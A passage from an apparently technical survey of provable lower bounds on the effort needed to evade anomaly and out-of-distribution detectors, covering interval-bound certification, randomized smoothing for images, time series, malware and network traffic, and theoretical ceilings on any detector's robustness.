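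On handwritten digits, with handwritten letters as the anomalies, the same method reached an AUROC of 0.990 without training on any letters. At the much larger budget of 0.3, the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.033 and the AUROC under attack was 0.538. Either the proof is very loose here or the attacks missed much better evasions, and it's unclear from these numbers which.

GOOD gives up some accuracy through its network design, because interval bounds stay usable only in fairly shallow networks. Bitterwolf and colleagues say that GOOD loses almost no accuracy, since an ordinary network of the same design also classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, but ResNet-18, a standard deeper network, gets 95.0%. When Meinke and colleagues retrained GOOD with a different collection of foreign images, its accuracy was about 87%. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, they couldn't get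 it above 25%.

### Joining a small certified network to a free classifier

ProoD, the detector in the aircraft test, avoids this loss by dividing the work between two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability p that an image is normal. A separate classifier, which can have any design, gives the probability of each class on the assumption that the image is normal. If the image is foreign, no class is a better guess than another, so each of the K classes gets 1/K. The combined probability of class y is

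p × (classifier's probability of y) + (1 − p)/K

The classifier's probability can't exceed 1. If interval bounds show that p is at most u everywhere within the budget, then

confidence ≤ ((K − 1)/K)·u + 1/K

With ten classes and u = 0.2, the confidence is at most 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.28. This bound holds even if the adversary fully controls the classifier's output, so only the discriminator has to be certified.

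The discriminator has five layers. It trains on unmodified normal images and on the worst case that the interval bounds allow for foreign images. It needs one bound per foreign image, whereas GOOD needs one for every pair of classes, and Meinke and colleagues found its training far more stable than GOOD's. They then freeze the discriminator and train the classifier on the combined output. Because the bounds don't constrain the classifier, the method also works on full-sized photographs, and they believe they were the first to give guarantees of this kind for such images.

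The discriminator is trained as if foreign images were as common as normal ones, which makes p rather low for all images and can hurt ordinary detection. Meinke and colleagues correct for this by adding a constant Δ to the discriminator's output, which multiplies the odds that an image is normal by e^Δ. For CIFAR-10 they use Δ = 3, a factor of about 20, which raises a bound of 0.2 on p to 0.83 and the bound on the confidence from 0.28 to 0.85. They chose Δ so that ordinary detection would be at least as good as with outlier exposure, a method that trains a classifier to be unsure about foreign images but does not defend against attacks.

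The table gives results at a budget of 0.01. Restricted ImageNet is the collection of animal photographs from the aircraft test.

| Normal images and anomalies | Detector | Classifier accuracy | AUROC, no attack | Guaranteed AUROC | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Ordinary classifier | 95.0% | 0.938 | none | 0.003 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.973 | none | 0.000 |
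| CIFAR-10, SVHN | GOOD, 80% version | 87.4% | 0.908 | 0.434 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Discriminator alone | – | 0.726 | 0.656 | 0.664 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.533 | 0.541 |
| Restricted ImageNet, aircraft | Ordinary classifier | 96.3% | 0.926 | none | 0.000 |
| Restricted ImageNet, aircraft | Outlier exposure | 97.1% | 0.997 | none | 0.004 |
| Restricted ImageNet, aircraft | ProoD | 97.3% | 0.998 | 0.674 | 0.679 |

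ProoD performs as well as the undefended detectors when there is no attack, and it has a guaranteed minimum score under attack, when theirs fall to about zero. On SVHN, that guaranteed score is higher than the scores ATOM and ACET reached under attack after retraining, which were 0.241 and 0.046. Meinke and colleagues had already refuted the published claims for those two defences.

The guarantee is still modest, and weaker than that of the discriminator on its own. An attacked foreign image can reach the highest confidence the formula allows for its p, because the adversary can push the classifier's probability for one class to 1. A normal image falls short of the maximum for its own p whenever the classifier gives its top class a probability below 1. Many normal images therefore receive lower confidence than the attacked ones. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC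 against SVHN was only 0.197, which means that the adversary can reverse most of the ranking.

The guarantees also depend on the foreign images used in training. They carried over to new kinds of anomaly and partly to a larger perturbation budget. At 8/255, about three times the training budget, the guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 fell from 0.461 to 0.392.

ProoD has a second guarantee, for inputs far from any data, where ordinary ReLU networks tend to become increasingly confident. The discriminator's final weights are all negative, which makes ProoD's confidence approach 1/K as an input moves away in almost any direction. The theorem doesn't give a distance at which this takes effect, so it provides no lower bound on the effort needed to evade the detector.

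### What the gap between proof and attack shows

On the main test sets, ProoD's guaranteed AUROC and its AUROC under attack differed by at most 0.014, so the interval bounds lose very little here, though they were crude in the two-unit example. The discriminator is shallow and has learned weights for which the bounds are tight. The small gap also implies that the attacks can make the classifier nearly certain of some class while pushing p close to its limit, as the formula assumes.

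The gap between the guarantee and the score under attack can be large. With random noise images as the anomalies for CIFAR-10, ProoD had a guarantee of 0.350 but scored 0.947 under attack. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack would lower the 0.947. They suggest that GOOD's wide gap on SVHN may have a similar cause. An attack on GOOD has to raise the confidence of an effectively random class, which makes the search harder.

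### No useful guarantee at a fixed threshold

Meinke and colleagues write in a paper revised in 2022 that no current method, including theirs, gives useful bounds on the worst-case miss rate, the share of anomalies an adversary can get accepted. They set the threshold so that 5% of normal images raise a false alarm. On all the main test sets, the proven upper bound on this miss rate was then at least 99.9% for ProoD and 100% for GOOD.

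This is unsurprising given the shift Δ. If the proof shows only that an attacked image's confidence is at most 0.85, it is useless unless the threshold is above 0.85. But the threshold must be low enough that 95% of normal images stay above it, including many the classifier is unsure about.

The aircraft test showed that the discriminator alone is an exception. The table shows the share of anomalies that it provably still flags at the 0.01 budget.

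| Normal images | Anomalies | Provably flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | Cars | 36.3% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Flowers | 34.8% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Aircraft | 32.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 15.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 2.5% |

Flagging images at random would catch 5%, so only the figures for Restricted ImageNet are of much use. Even there, the discriminator fails completely on images of smooth noise. Meinke and colleagues list the discriminator only for reference because it can't classify images, but a security team that only wants to flag anomalies doesn't need it to classify them.

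An operator could also run both detectors and flag whatever either one flags. The false alarm rate would be at most 10%, the sum of the two rates, and might be lower because the detectors probably flag some of the same normal images. On the aircraft, the miss rate would be at most 0.5% without an attack, thanks to ProoD, and at most 67.8% under attack, thanks to the discriminator. These limits are calculated from the published figures.

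The gap that Meinke and colleagues described still seems to be open. Much of the later work uses adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, and then tests the network with attacks. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked earlier detectors at a budget of 8/255 and found that almost all did worse than chance. They then proposed their own adversarially trained detector. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *RODEO*, list ProoD among the robust detectors whose results are still unsatisfactory. They use an image generator to make training anomalies that look much like normal images, and report gains of up to 0.50 in AUROC under attack. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, combine the median score over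 noisy copies of an image with a measure of how much the scores vary, and also test their detector with attacks. Each of these detectors may be much harder to evade than ProoD, but testing with attacks doesn't establish a lower bound on the effort needed to evade them.

A recent certificate does hold at a fixed operating point, but it covers false alarms, not misses. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) certifies the false alarm rate of a detector that keeps learning from the inputs it receives, even when some of them are malicious. In one test, an adversary moved each anomaly towards the most similar normal example. When the anomalies had moved three quarters of the way, the miss rate had risen from 38.5% to 99.6%, while the false alarm rate had stayed within its certified limit.

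Some classifiers trained on labelled malicious examples, such as the tree ensembles that Zaro certified in 2026, have proved miss rates at a fixed threshold. Their training data included the kinds of attack they are meant to catch.

### What tighter verifiers add

More careful methods track how different units depend on the same inputs. CROWN bounds each activation above and below with straight lines, rewrites the resulting expressions in terms of the original features, and only then chooses the features' worst values. In the two-unit example, both hidden units stay positive for every input within the budget, so CROWN needs no approximation. The score becomes 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.5, in which x₂ appears only once, and the method gives the exact evasion effort of 0.175. *TorchLean* (2026) treats interval bounds as a fast baseline and CROWN as a way to tighten them.

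The approximation occurs at units whose incoming value z may be positive or negative. Suppose z lies between −1 and 1. Interval bounds allow the ReLU's output to be anything from 0 to 1, whatever z is. The straight-line limit allows at most (z + 1)/2, so the output must be 0 when z is −1. But at z = 0 it still allows an output as high as 0.5, although the true output is 0.

Treating positive and negative z as separate cases removes this error. β-CROWN splits selected units in this way, which gives tighter bounds for a modest increase in computation, according to *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026). Splitting every such unit would give the exact answer, but 30 of them can produce about a billion cases. The general problem is NP-hard, so any fast method has to be loose for some networks and budgets.

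The benefit of a tighter method also depends on the norm. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) tested several verifiers with ℓ2 budgets on networks trained to have small Lipschitz constants. A refined version of CROWN gave extremely loose bounds in almost all cases, and a simple Lipschitz bound did better. The paper's new method, designed for ℓ2, came closest to the results of attacks.

In anomaly detection, tighter verifiers help most with networks that were not trained for certification. *Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021) raised the guaranteed AUROC of one such network from 0 to 0.29, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and CIFAR-100 as the anomalies. That is still worse than chance, and Meinke and colleagues note that training with interval bounds, as GOOD does, gives much better guarantees than this kind of verification after training.

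A better verifier could improve ProoD's guarantees only slightly. On the aircraft, the attacks have already lowered the AUROC to 0.679, so no verifier can raise the guarantee of 0.674 above that. At the threshold with 5% false alarms, a perfect verifier could raise the share of aircraft that the discriminator provably flags from 32.2% to at most 33.5%. For the joined detector, that share would stay at zero, because the attacks got every aircraft accepted. Using a larger discriminator isn't an easy way to improve the guarantee either, since Meinke and colleagues tried ten designs of five to eight layers and found no link between size and guarantee.

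## Bounds from averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the detector on each noisy copy and averages the results. It needs only the detector's outputs, so it works with networks of any size or design. The average can change only gradually as the input moves, however steep the original score is. The resulting lower bound on evasion effort applies to the averaged detector, so the operator has to use that detector instead of the original.

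### How far the average can fall

Suppose the original score f always lies between l and u. The smoothed score g(x) is the average of f(x + η), where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every feature. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ(1.64) is about 0.95, so Φ⁻¹(0.95) is about 1.64.

Suppose an adversary moves x by an ℓ2 distance r to x′. To find the lowest possible g(x′), we consider every score function whose average around x is g(x) and pick the one with the lowest average around x′. That function gives high scores to the noisy inputs that are much more likely to come from x than from x′, and low scores to the rest. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two likelihoods depends only on the position along the line from x to x′, so the worst function equals u on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular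 to that line and l on the far side.

Let q = (g(x) − l)/(u − l), which rescales the smoothed score to lie between 0 and 1. For the average around x to be right, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(q) beyond x. After the move, it lies only σΦ⁻¹(q) − r beyond x′. This gives the bound, which Liu and colleagues state in an appendix:

g(x′) ≥ l + (u − l) · Φ(Φ⁻¹((g(x) − l)/(u − l)) − r/σ)

The detector accepts x′ only if g(x′) is at or below the threshold t. Solving for r gives the floor:

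minimal evasion cost of x ≥ σ · [Φ⁻¹((g(x) − l)/(u − l)) − Φ⁻¹((t − l)/(u − l))]

For example, suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, σ = 0.25, and an input has a smoothed score of 0.95. At a threshold of 0.5, the lower bound is 0.25 × (1.64 − 0), or 0.41. At a threshold of 0.8, it is 0.25 × (1.64 − 0.84), or 0.20. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 to reduce false alarms therefore cuts the bound for this input by about half.

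The smoothed score also has a Lipschitz constant, (u − l)/(σ√(2π)), which is about 1.60 here. Dividing the margin of 0.45 by this constant gives a lower bound of 0.28. The formula above gives a higher bound because the smoothed score can be that steep only near the middle of its range.

Doubling the noise would double the lower bound if the smoothed score stayed at 0.95, but noise also hides the features that distinguish anomalies from normal inputs. Stoica and colleagues measured this effect in an image detector that uses noisy copies. Without any attack, its average AUROC fell from 0.91 at σ = 0.025 to 0.85 at 0.1 and 0.59 at 0.25.

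### Sampling error and running cost

Computing g(x) exactly for a neural network is infeasible, so a program averages the scores of n noisy copies of x and computes a lower bound on g(x) that holds with probability at least 1 − β. For scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives this bound as the measured average minus √(ln(1/β)/(2n)). With 1,000 copies and β = 0.001, a measured average of 0.95 gives a lower bound of 0.89, and the floor at a threshold of 0.5 drops from 0.41 to 0.31. With 10,000 copies, the floor is 0.37.

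Many programs instead record only whether the detector flags each copy, and flag the input if the detector flags more than half of them. The formula still applies, with every score equal to 0 or 1. Because the sample is finite, the proved share is only β^(1/n) even when the detector flags every copy, and this limits the floor. The limits below are for σ = 0.25 and β = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Proved share if all are flagged | Largest possible floor |
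|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 0.95 |

Each tenfold increase in computation raises the lower bound by less than the previous increase did. Each certificate also has a small chance of error, at most β. At β = 0.001, up to about 1,000 in a million certificates could be wrong.

A defender can compute certificates offline for a collection of known attacks, using many random copies of each input, and run the live detector with fewer copies. The live decision is then less reliable for inputs close to the threshold t. If an adversary's altered input has a smoothed score just above t, it counts as flagged under the certificate, but the live detector, which estimates the score from only a few copies, may accept it nearly half the time.

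The extra computation depends on the detector and the number of copies. Stoica and colleagues process 25 copies of an image together on a graphics processor, which takes 11.4 milliseconds per image instead of 9.6. A security team that screens a million events a day with 1,000 copies each has to run its detector a billion times a day.

### From straight-line distance to warping distance

Anomaly scores for time series often have no upper limit, so the formula for scores between l and u doesn't apply to them directly. Liu and colleagues use the median score of the noisy copies instead of the mean. The median exceeds the threshold exactly when the detector flags more than half of the copies, so the argument for flags also applies to the median. If the detector flags at least 84.1% of all noisy copies of x, the median stays above the threshold for every change to x with ℓ2 norm smaller than σ,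 because Φ(1) is 0.841.

This gives a lower bound r on the ℓ2 distance. To convert it to a lower bound on the dynamic time warping distance, Liu and colleagues use the Keogh lower bound to find how small the warping distance could be for any series more than r away in ℓ2. The Keogh bound assumes that an alignment pairs only readings at most w time steps apart.

The Keogh bound uses an envelope around x. At each time step, the top of the envelope is the highest reading within w steps and the bottom is the lowest. A warping can match any reading inside the envelope with little or no error, so the bound is the ℓ2 norm of the amounts by which x′ falls outside it.

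The slack at a time step is the largest change possible there without leaving the envelope. Let R be the ℓ2 length of the vector of slacks. If r is at most R, an adversary can keep the whole change inside the envelope, and the warping floor is 0. If r is greater than R, the triangle inequality shows that at least r − R of the change must lie outside the envelope.

For the series (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) with w = 1, the three middle readings each have a slack of 1 and the outer two have none, so R is √3, or about 1.73. An ℓ2 floor of 2 gives a warping floor of about 0.27, and an ℓ2 floor of √3 or less gives no warping floor. Series with sharp spikes are therefore hard to certify, and so are long windows, because more readings contribute slack.

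Liu and colleagues print a different formula for the warping floor, √(M² + r² − R²) − M, where M is the largest single slack. In the example it gives 0.41. Their proof assumes that the series with the smallest Keogh bound at a given ℓ2 distance exceeds the envelope at only one time step, but spreading the excess over several steps in proportion to their slack makes the bound smaller. The altered series (0, 1.15, −0.15, 1.15, 0) is 2 away in ℓ2 and has a Keogh bound of 0.27. Its actual warping distance is larger than that, so the example doesn't disprove the printed floor, but the proof establishes only r − R. With 50 equal slacks of 0.05 and an ℓ2 floor of 0.5, the printed formula gives 0.31, while the proof establishes only 0.15.

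The experiments used three detectors trained without labelled anomalies. COUTA and DeepSVDDTS are one-class detectors, and TimesNet is a general neural network for time series. The eight data sets include spacecraft telemetry, readings from computer servers, card payments and water monitoring. The default settings were σ = 0.5, 1,000 noisy copies, windows of 50 readings and w = 4.

The share of test windows with a certified floor above 0 ranged from 11% to almost 100%, and the average floor from 0.011 to 0.351. The error in the formula affects the size of these floors but not whether they are above 0. For DeepSVDDTS on the water data, 99.5% of windows were certified, the average floor was 0.189, and detection performance did not drop.

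A high certified share can be misleading. On the card payments, COUTA's certified share was 99.9% of windows, but its AUROC was 0.30, worse than guessing. The share also includes normal inputs that stay accepted, and only 0.17% of the payment data is anomalous, so the share is a poor measure of resistance to evasion.

Liu and colleagues partly address this with a certified F1 score. F1 combines the share of anomalies detected with the share of alarms that are correct, and the certified version counts an anomaly as detected only if its floor is at least as large as the budget. On soil-moisture telemetry from a satellite, COUTA's F1 was 0.96 without an attack, and its certified F1 was about 0.5 at a warping budget of 0.2. The certified figure depends on the printed formula, so the F1 that the proof supports may be lower.

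The largest published warping floors, which go up to 2.35, can't follow from the settings described. With 1,000 copies, σ = 0.5 and a 0.1% chance of error, the method can't certify an ℓ2 floor above 1.23, and a warping floor can't exceed the ℓ2 floor it comes from.

Adding more noise raised the floors but eventually damaged detection. For COUTA on the server data, the average floor rose from 0.025 at σ = 0.1 to 0.456 at σ = 2, while the F1 score first rose from 0.50 to 0.67 and then dropped to 0.32. With windows of 100 readings, allowing more warping reduced the certified share from 80% at w = 2 to 63% at w = 10.

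The paper's best-known result, an improvement of 18.7 points in F1, was measured under attack rather than certified. On one data set, an attack with a warping budget of 1 reduced the undefended COUTA's F1 from 0.68 to 0.08. Under attack, a standard ℓ2 smoothing defence scored 0.76 and the new method scored 0.95. Converting a certificate to warping distance changes the certified lower bound but not the detector's decisions, so the improvement must come from other differences between the defences, probably the median and a step that removes some of the noise before scoring.

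### Smoothing for out-of-distribution detection

In out-of-distribution detection, smoothing limits how far an adversary can raise a classifier's confidence on an image from outside the training distribution. The bound uses the same formula, with a plus sign instead of the minus. If σ is 0.12 and the smoothed confidence is 0.3, an ℓ2 change of 0.12 can raise that confidence to at most 0.68.

Franco and colleagues build their detector, DISTRO, from ProoD, which combines a classifier with a small discriminator certified by interval bounds. DISTRO leaves the discriminator unchanged but adds noise to the image and passes it through a diffusion denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, before the image reaches the classifier. The table gives averages over several sets of foreign images. The attacks and the guarantee both use an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01.

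| Normal images | Detector | AUROC, no attack | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ProoD | 0.987 | 0.642 | 0.596 |
| CIFAR-10 | DISTRO | 0.987 | 0.832 | 0.595 |
| CIFAR-100 | ProoD | 0.909 | 0.438 | 0.377 |
| CIFAR-100 | DISTRO | 0.909 | 0.628 | 0.375 |

The denoiser makes the detector much harder to evade with the attacks tried, but it doesn't improve the proved limit, which comes from the discriminator alone. At a threshold with 5% false alarms on CIFAR-10, the attacks got 35% of foreign images past DISTRO and 86% past ProoD, while the proved limit for both was 100%. Part of the improvement may reflect weaker attacks, since Franco and colleagues note that the denoiser's randomness makes standard attacks much less effective. When they retrained both methods with the same classifier design and training images, the AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 was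 0.717 for DISTRO and 0.646 for ProoD.

The paper also proposes an ℓ2 certificate that works for any classifier. If the smoothed confidence p is above 0.5, the confidence can't exceed p + 0.80·Φ⁻¹(p) after any change smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). The theorem is correct but of little use for detection. The bound exceeds 1, the highest possible confidence, once p is above about 0.66. It also doesn't cover images whose p is 0.5 or less, which are the ones a detector is most likely to flag.

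Using this theorem, Franco and colleagues report a "guaranteed" ℓ2 AUROC of 0.890 for DISTRO on CIFAR-10, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. This figure isn't a lower bound on the AUROC at any fixed budget. The calculation gives every image with p at or below 0.5 a score of 0, as if an adversary couldn't raise its confidence, and uses a different radius for each of the other images. It also replaces the confidence of normal images with an upper bound, which makes them easier to tell apart from foreign ones. The basic smoothing formula would give a valid figure, since it applies at every p and every budget.

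ROSS, the detector from Stoica and colleagues that combines a median score with a measure of spread, has no proved bound. It uses 25 noisy copies with σ = 0.1. If the median is high enough to suggest a normal image, ROSS raises the score further, and by more when the copies' scores are close together. The idea is that scores for foreign images tend to be less stable under noise.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, attacks on foreign images cut the AUROC of one base score from well above chance to 0.18, while the ROSS version of that score still had an AUROC of 0.59. Most of these attacks targeted the base score rather than ROSS. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at ROSS, with five noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, and found it slightly weaker than the standard one. They argue that the base score gives an attacker a more precise direction, but a different attack on ROSS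 might do better.

One could prove a bound for ROSS at a particular threshold. The bonus starts only when the median exceeds a cutoff that 5% of normal validation images fall below. If the operator uses that cutoff as the threshold, ROSS accepts an image exactly when the median exceeds it, and the median argument applies. But with 25 copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the bound couldn't exceed 0.07 in ℓ2, which guarantees only a third of one brightness step in ℓ∞. Even 10,000 copies would guarantee less than 1.5 steps, and the weakest attack in the tests was allowed two.

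### Deleting bytes at random

For program files, Huang and colleagues replace Gaussian noise with random deletions. Their method, RS-Del, makes many copies of a file, deletes each byte of each copy independently with probability p, and runs a supervised malware classifier on what remains. RS-Del flags the file if the classifier labels a large enough share of the copies malicious.

The proof compares a file with a version that differs by r insertions, deletions or substitutions. Suppose we make the same random choices for all the bytes that the two files share. If every edited byte is also deleted, the remaining copies are identical, and the classifier gives them the same label. This happens with probability at least p^r. The edits can therefore lower the share of copies classified as malicious by at most 1 − p^r. If the share is μ and the threshold is ν, the certified edit distance is

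log(1 + ν − μ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.995, a share of 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5, the floor is 119 edits. If every copy is classified as malicious, the floor rises to 138, the most the method can prove at this threshold. The table compares this limit with the median certified distance on one malware collection.

| Probability of deletion | Accuracy | Median certified edits | Largest possible |
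|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The classifier without smoothing was 98.9% accurate. Surprisingly, a classifier can still recognise malware from one byte in 200. Huang and colleagues trained the classifier on files with random deletions because classifiers trained in the usual way generally do badly with smoothing. On a second, harder collection, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 86.9% at a deletion probability of 99%.

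The medians are so close to the limit that making the classifier more certain would barely increase them. Lowering the threshold for calling a file malicious does increase them. At a deletion probability of 99.5%, Huang and colleagues raised the median for malicious files to as many as 582 edits without losing accuracy. The formula gives a bound that high only if the threshold is about 5% or less, which means a file is flagged even if the classifier considers only one copy in 20 malicious.

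Huang and colleagues examined a widely used set of hand-written malware rules to judge how much protection this gives. In a sample of files, 83% of the rule matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes, so an attacker could probably evade most of those rules by editing that few bytes. RS-Del provably classifies 91% of test files correctly under edits of that size. But its median lower bound of 137 bytes is only 0.06% of a file's length, and pasting in a block of code easily exceeds it.

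Huang and colleagues tested six published attacks, four of which made more edits than the method can certify. Compared with the unsmoothed classifier, RS-Del still lowered the success rate of four of the six, including a drop of 20 percentage points for an attack that previously had no known defence. These results are empirical, so they don't extend the lower bound.

The proof uses only the decisions on the copies, so it would also apply to an anomaly detector trained only on harmless programs. Such a detector would have to recognise a normal program with almost all its bytes missing, with no malware examples for comparison. Huang and colleagues tested only supervised classifiers.

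### Adding noise only where the sender has control

In network traffic, a remote attacker can choose the sizes of outgoing packets but not the number of bytes that the server sends back. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, therefore adds Gaussian noise only to features that the sender sets directly, such as ports, packet counts and TCP flags. There are 14 to 27 of these features, depending on the data set.

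The detectors are two large language models, each with eight billion parameters, which read a connection's features as text and assign the connection to a traffic category. They are also supervised. The smoothing formula applies to the chosen features as it does to a full input. At a threshold of one half, the floor is σΦ⁻¹(q), where q is the proved share of noisy copies that get the winning label. If q isn't above one half, the detector abstains.

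Models trained only on clean traffic classified noisy copies of it poorly. At σ = 0.25, Li could certify correct answers for only 14–33% of connections in three of four combinations of model and data set, and for 57% in the fourth. Adding two noisy copies of each training example raised these figures to 68–100%. On a third data set, of traffic from internet-connected devices, Li could certify at most 24% with two noisy copies per example, but 76% for one model and 69% for the other with four.

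Restricting the noise to the sender's features improved results by up to 72 percentage points compared with adding noise to every feature, but most of that difference came from certifying a model with a different kind of noise from the one it was trained on. When Li trained the comparison model on noise in all features, the advantage shrank to 4–19 points on the one data set for which Li gives that figure. Certifying with noise on a random set of features, again with matching training, came within two points on average. The most important factor is whether the model has learned to handle the noise used in the certificate.

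Each copy requires running a language model, so Li uses only 200 copies per connection. With that many copies, σ = 0.25 and a 0.1% chance of error, the largest possible floor is 0.456. The median floor in the study is about 0.45 at σ = 0.25, close to this limit, and rises to about 0.96 at σ = 1. Using more copies would raise the limit.

If the adversary may change each feature by up to 0.05 of its full range, the ℓ2 change is at most 0.19 with 14 features and 0.25 with 25. Li certifies 55–100% of the connections in the first two data sets at these distances. If the per-feature limit is 0.15, the certified distance must be at least 0.56 with 14 features and 0.75 with 25, which no connection can reach at σ = 0.25 with 200 copies.

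These lower bounds don't cover some changes that are easy to make. A sender can switch a TCP flag at will, but Li encodes each flag as 0 or 1, so switching one is an ℓ2 change of 1, which is more than the median lower bound at every noise level. The certificate for a typical connection therefore doesn't cover that change. Li considers the certificate conservative because an adversary limited to a distance of 0.15 can't switch a flag, but a real sender isn't held to that limit.

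The certificate also assumes that all other features stay fixed. Li excludes features that the sender influences only indirectly, such as average flow rates. But a sender who changes the size or number of packets is likely to change some of these averages too. The altered connection then lies outside the certified region, even if the directly controlled features change only slightly.

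## Limits that no detector can exceed

Each lower bound so far applies to one particular detector. The data also limit how large such a bound can be for any detector. If malicious inputs lie close to normal ones, no training method or proof technique can make evasion hard, and the defender has to find features that separate them better.

### The nearest normal input

A detector has to accept most normal inputs, and an adversary can always give a malicious input the features of an accepted one. The minimum effort needed to evade the detector is therefore at most the distance from the malicious input to the nearest normal input that the detector accepts.

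A detector's false alarm rate limits how far it can force an attacker to change a malicious input. Suppose more than 1% of normal data lie within a distance r of a malicious input x. Any detector with a false alarm rate of 1% must accept some of that data, so an attacker can evade it by changing x by a distance of at most r. No valid proof can therefore give x a certified radius above r. To estimate r from 10,000 normal inputs, a security team can measure the distance from x to each of them and take the 101st smallest.

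This ceiling applies to lists of features. A real attack can take more effort, because it may be unable to copy a normal input exactly and still work.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) gives an example of a claim that exceeds the limit. A published detector of altered handwritten digits was said to miss at most 5% of attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 8.9, at a false alarm rate of up to 20%. That budget is much larger than the average distance from a digit image to the nearest image of a different digit, so an adversary can usually replace a digit with a genuine image of another one, which no detector can recognise as altered.

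The limit for a single input is loose because it lets the detector use all its false alarms around that input. Considering all malicious inputs together gives tighter limits. Researchers usually state these as lower bounds on the error of any classifier under attack. Such bounds place an upper limit on the evasion effort that anyone can prove, though they are easily confused with lower bounds on that effort. If every detector misses at least 30% of malicious inputs at a budget of 2, no detector can have a certified radius above 2 for more than 70% of them.

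### Two bell curves

Suppose each input has one feature. Normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and malicious inputs follow a bell curve with mean 6 and the same standard deviation. An operator who tolerates 1% false alarms flags everything above 2.33. The table shows the share of malicious inputs that are still flagged when the adversary may shift each one by a limited amount.

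| Largest shift | Detected at 1% false alarms | Detected at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 2 | 95% | 99% |
| 3 | 75% | 91% |
| 4 | 37% | 64% |
| 5 | 9% | 26% |
| 6 | 1% | 5% |

No other detector can guarantee more. Suppose the adversary ignores the detector and lowers every malicious input by exactly 4. The malicious inputs now follow a bell curve with mean 2, and every detector has to distinguish them from normal inputs. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best rule at a given false alarm rate flags the inputs with the highest ratio of malicious density to normal density. This ratio is e^(2x−2), which rises with x, so the best rule flags every input above a threshold. At a 1% false alarm rate the threshold is 2.33, and 37% of the shifted inputs lie above it.

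Lowering an input by the full 4 is the most damaging change an adversary can make, and the threshold detector still catches 37% of malicious inputs after it, so the limit is exact. The median malicious input is 3.67 above the threshold, so no detector with 1% false alarms can certify robustness to changes larger than 3.67 for more than half of the malicious inputs.

Reaching this limit requires the information that attacks lie above the normal data. An anomaly detector trained only on normal data lacks this information and would probably flag both tails, accepting everything between −2.58 and 2.58. It would then catch 92% of malicious inputs after shifts of 2 and 28% after shifts of 4.

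*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) solves the Gaussian case for any number of features when both classes have the same covariance. Its adversary may alter inputs of both classes, but the argument also works when only malicious inputs change. In the solution, the best detector is linear, and the adversary adds the same vector to every malicious input, chosen to minimise the Mahalanobis distance between the class centres.

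An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget can make weak features useless to a detector. Take 100 uncorrelated features with standard deviation 1. The malicious mean differs from the normal mean by 3 in one feature and by 0.5 in each of the other 99. Without an attack, the best detector uses all the features and catches over 99.9% of malicious inputs at a 1% false alarm rate. If the adversary can change every feature by up to 0.5, the 99 weak features carry no information, and the best possible detection rate at the same false alarm rate is 57%. The detector that achieves this uses only the strong feature, so it catches only 75% of malicious inputs without an attack. Bhagoji and colleagues note that the best classifier depends on the adversary's budget, which forces a choice between accuracy with and without an attack.

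### Pairing malicious inputs with normal ones

Bhagoji and colleagues also have a theorem for data of any shape. If an adversary can turn a pair of examples, one from each class, into the same input, no classifier can label both correctly. The theorem assigns the value 0 to such a pair and 1 to every other pair. When the adversary can move each example by up to β, a pair has the value 0 if its members are at most 2β apart.

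The next step is to pair the examples of one class with those of the other at the lowest total cost. This is an optimal transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to move a pile of earth into a hole of a given shape. Let C be the average cost per pair in the best pairing. If the classes are equally common, the smallest error that any classifier can achieve under attack is

(1 − C)/2

Any classifier must misclassify at least one of the two examples in every pair with a cost of 0, which is the easy half of the proof. The harder half is to show that some classifier makes no more errors than this minimum.

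An adversary who alters only malicious inputs, by up to ε, can move a malicious input exactly onto a normal one if they are at most ε apart. The detector must then either flag the normal input, which is a false alarm, or accept the malicious one. This gives, for any pairing,

false alarm rate + miss rate under attack ≥ share of pairs at most ε apart

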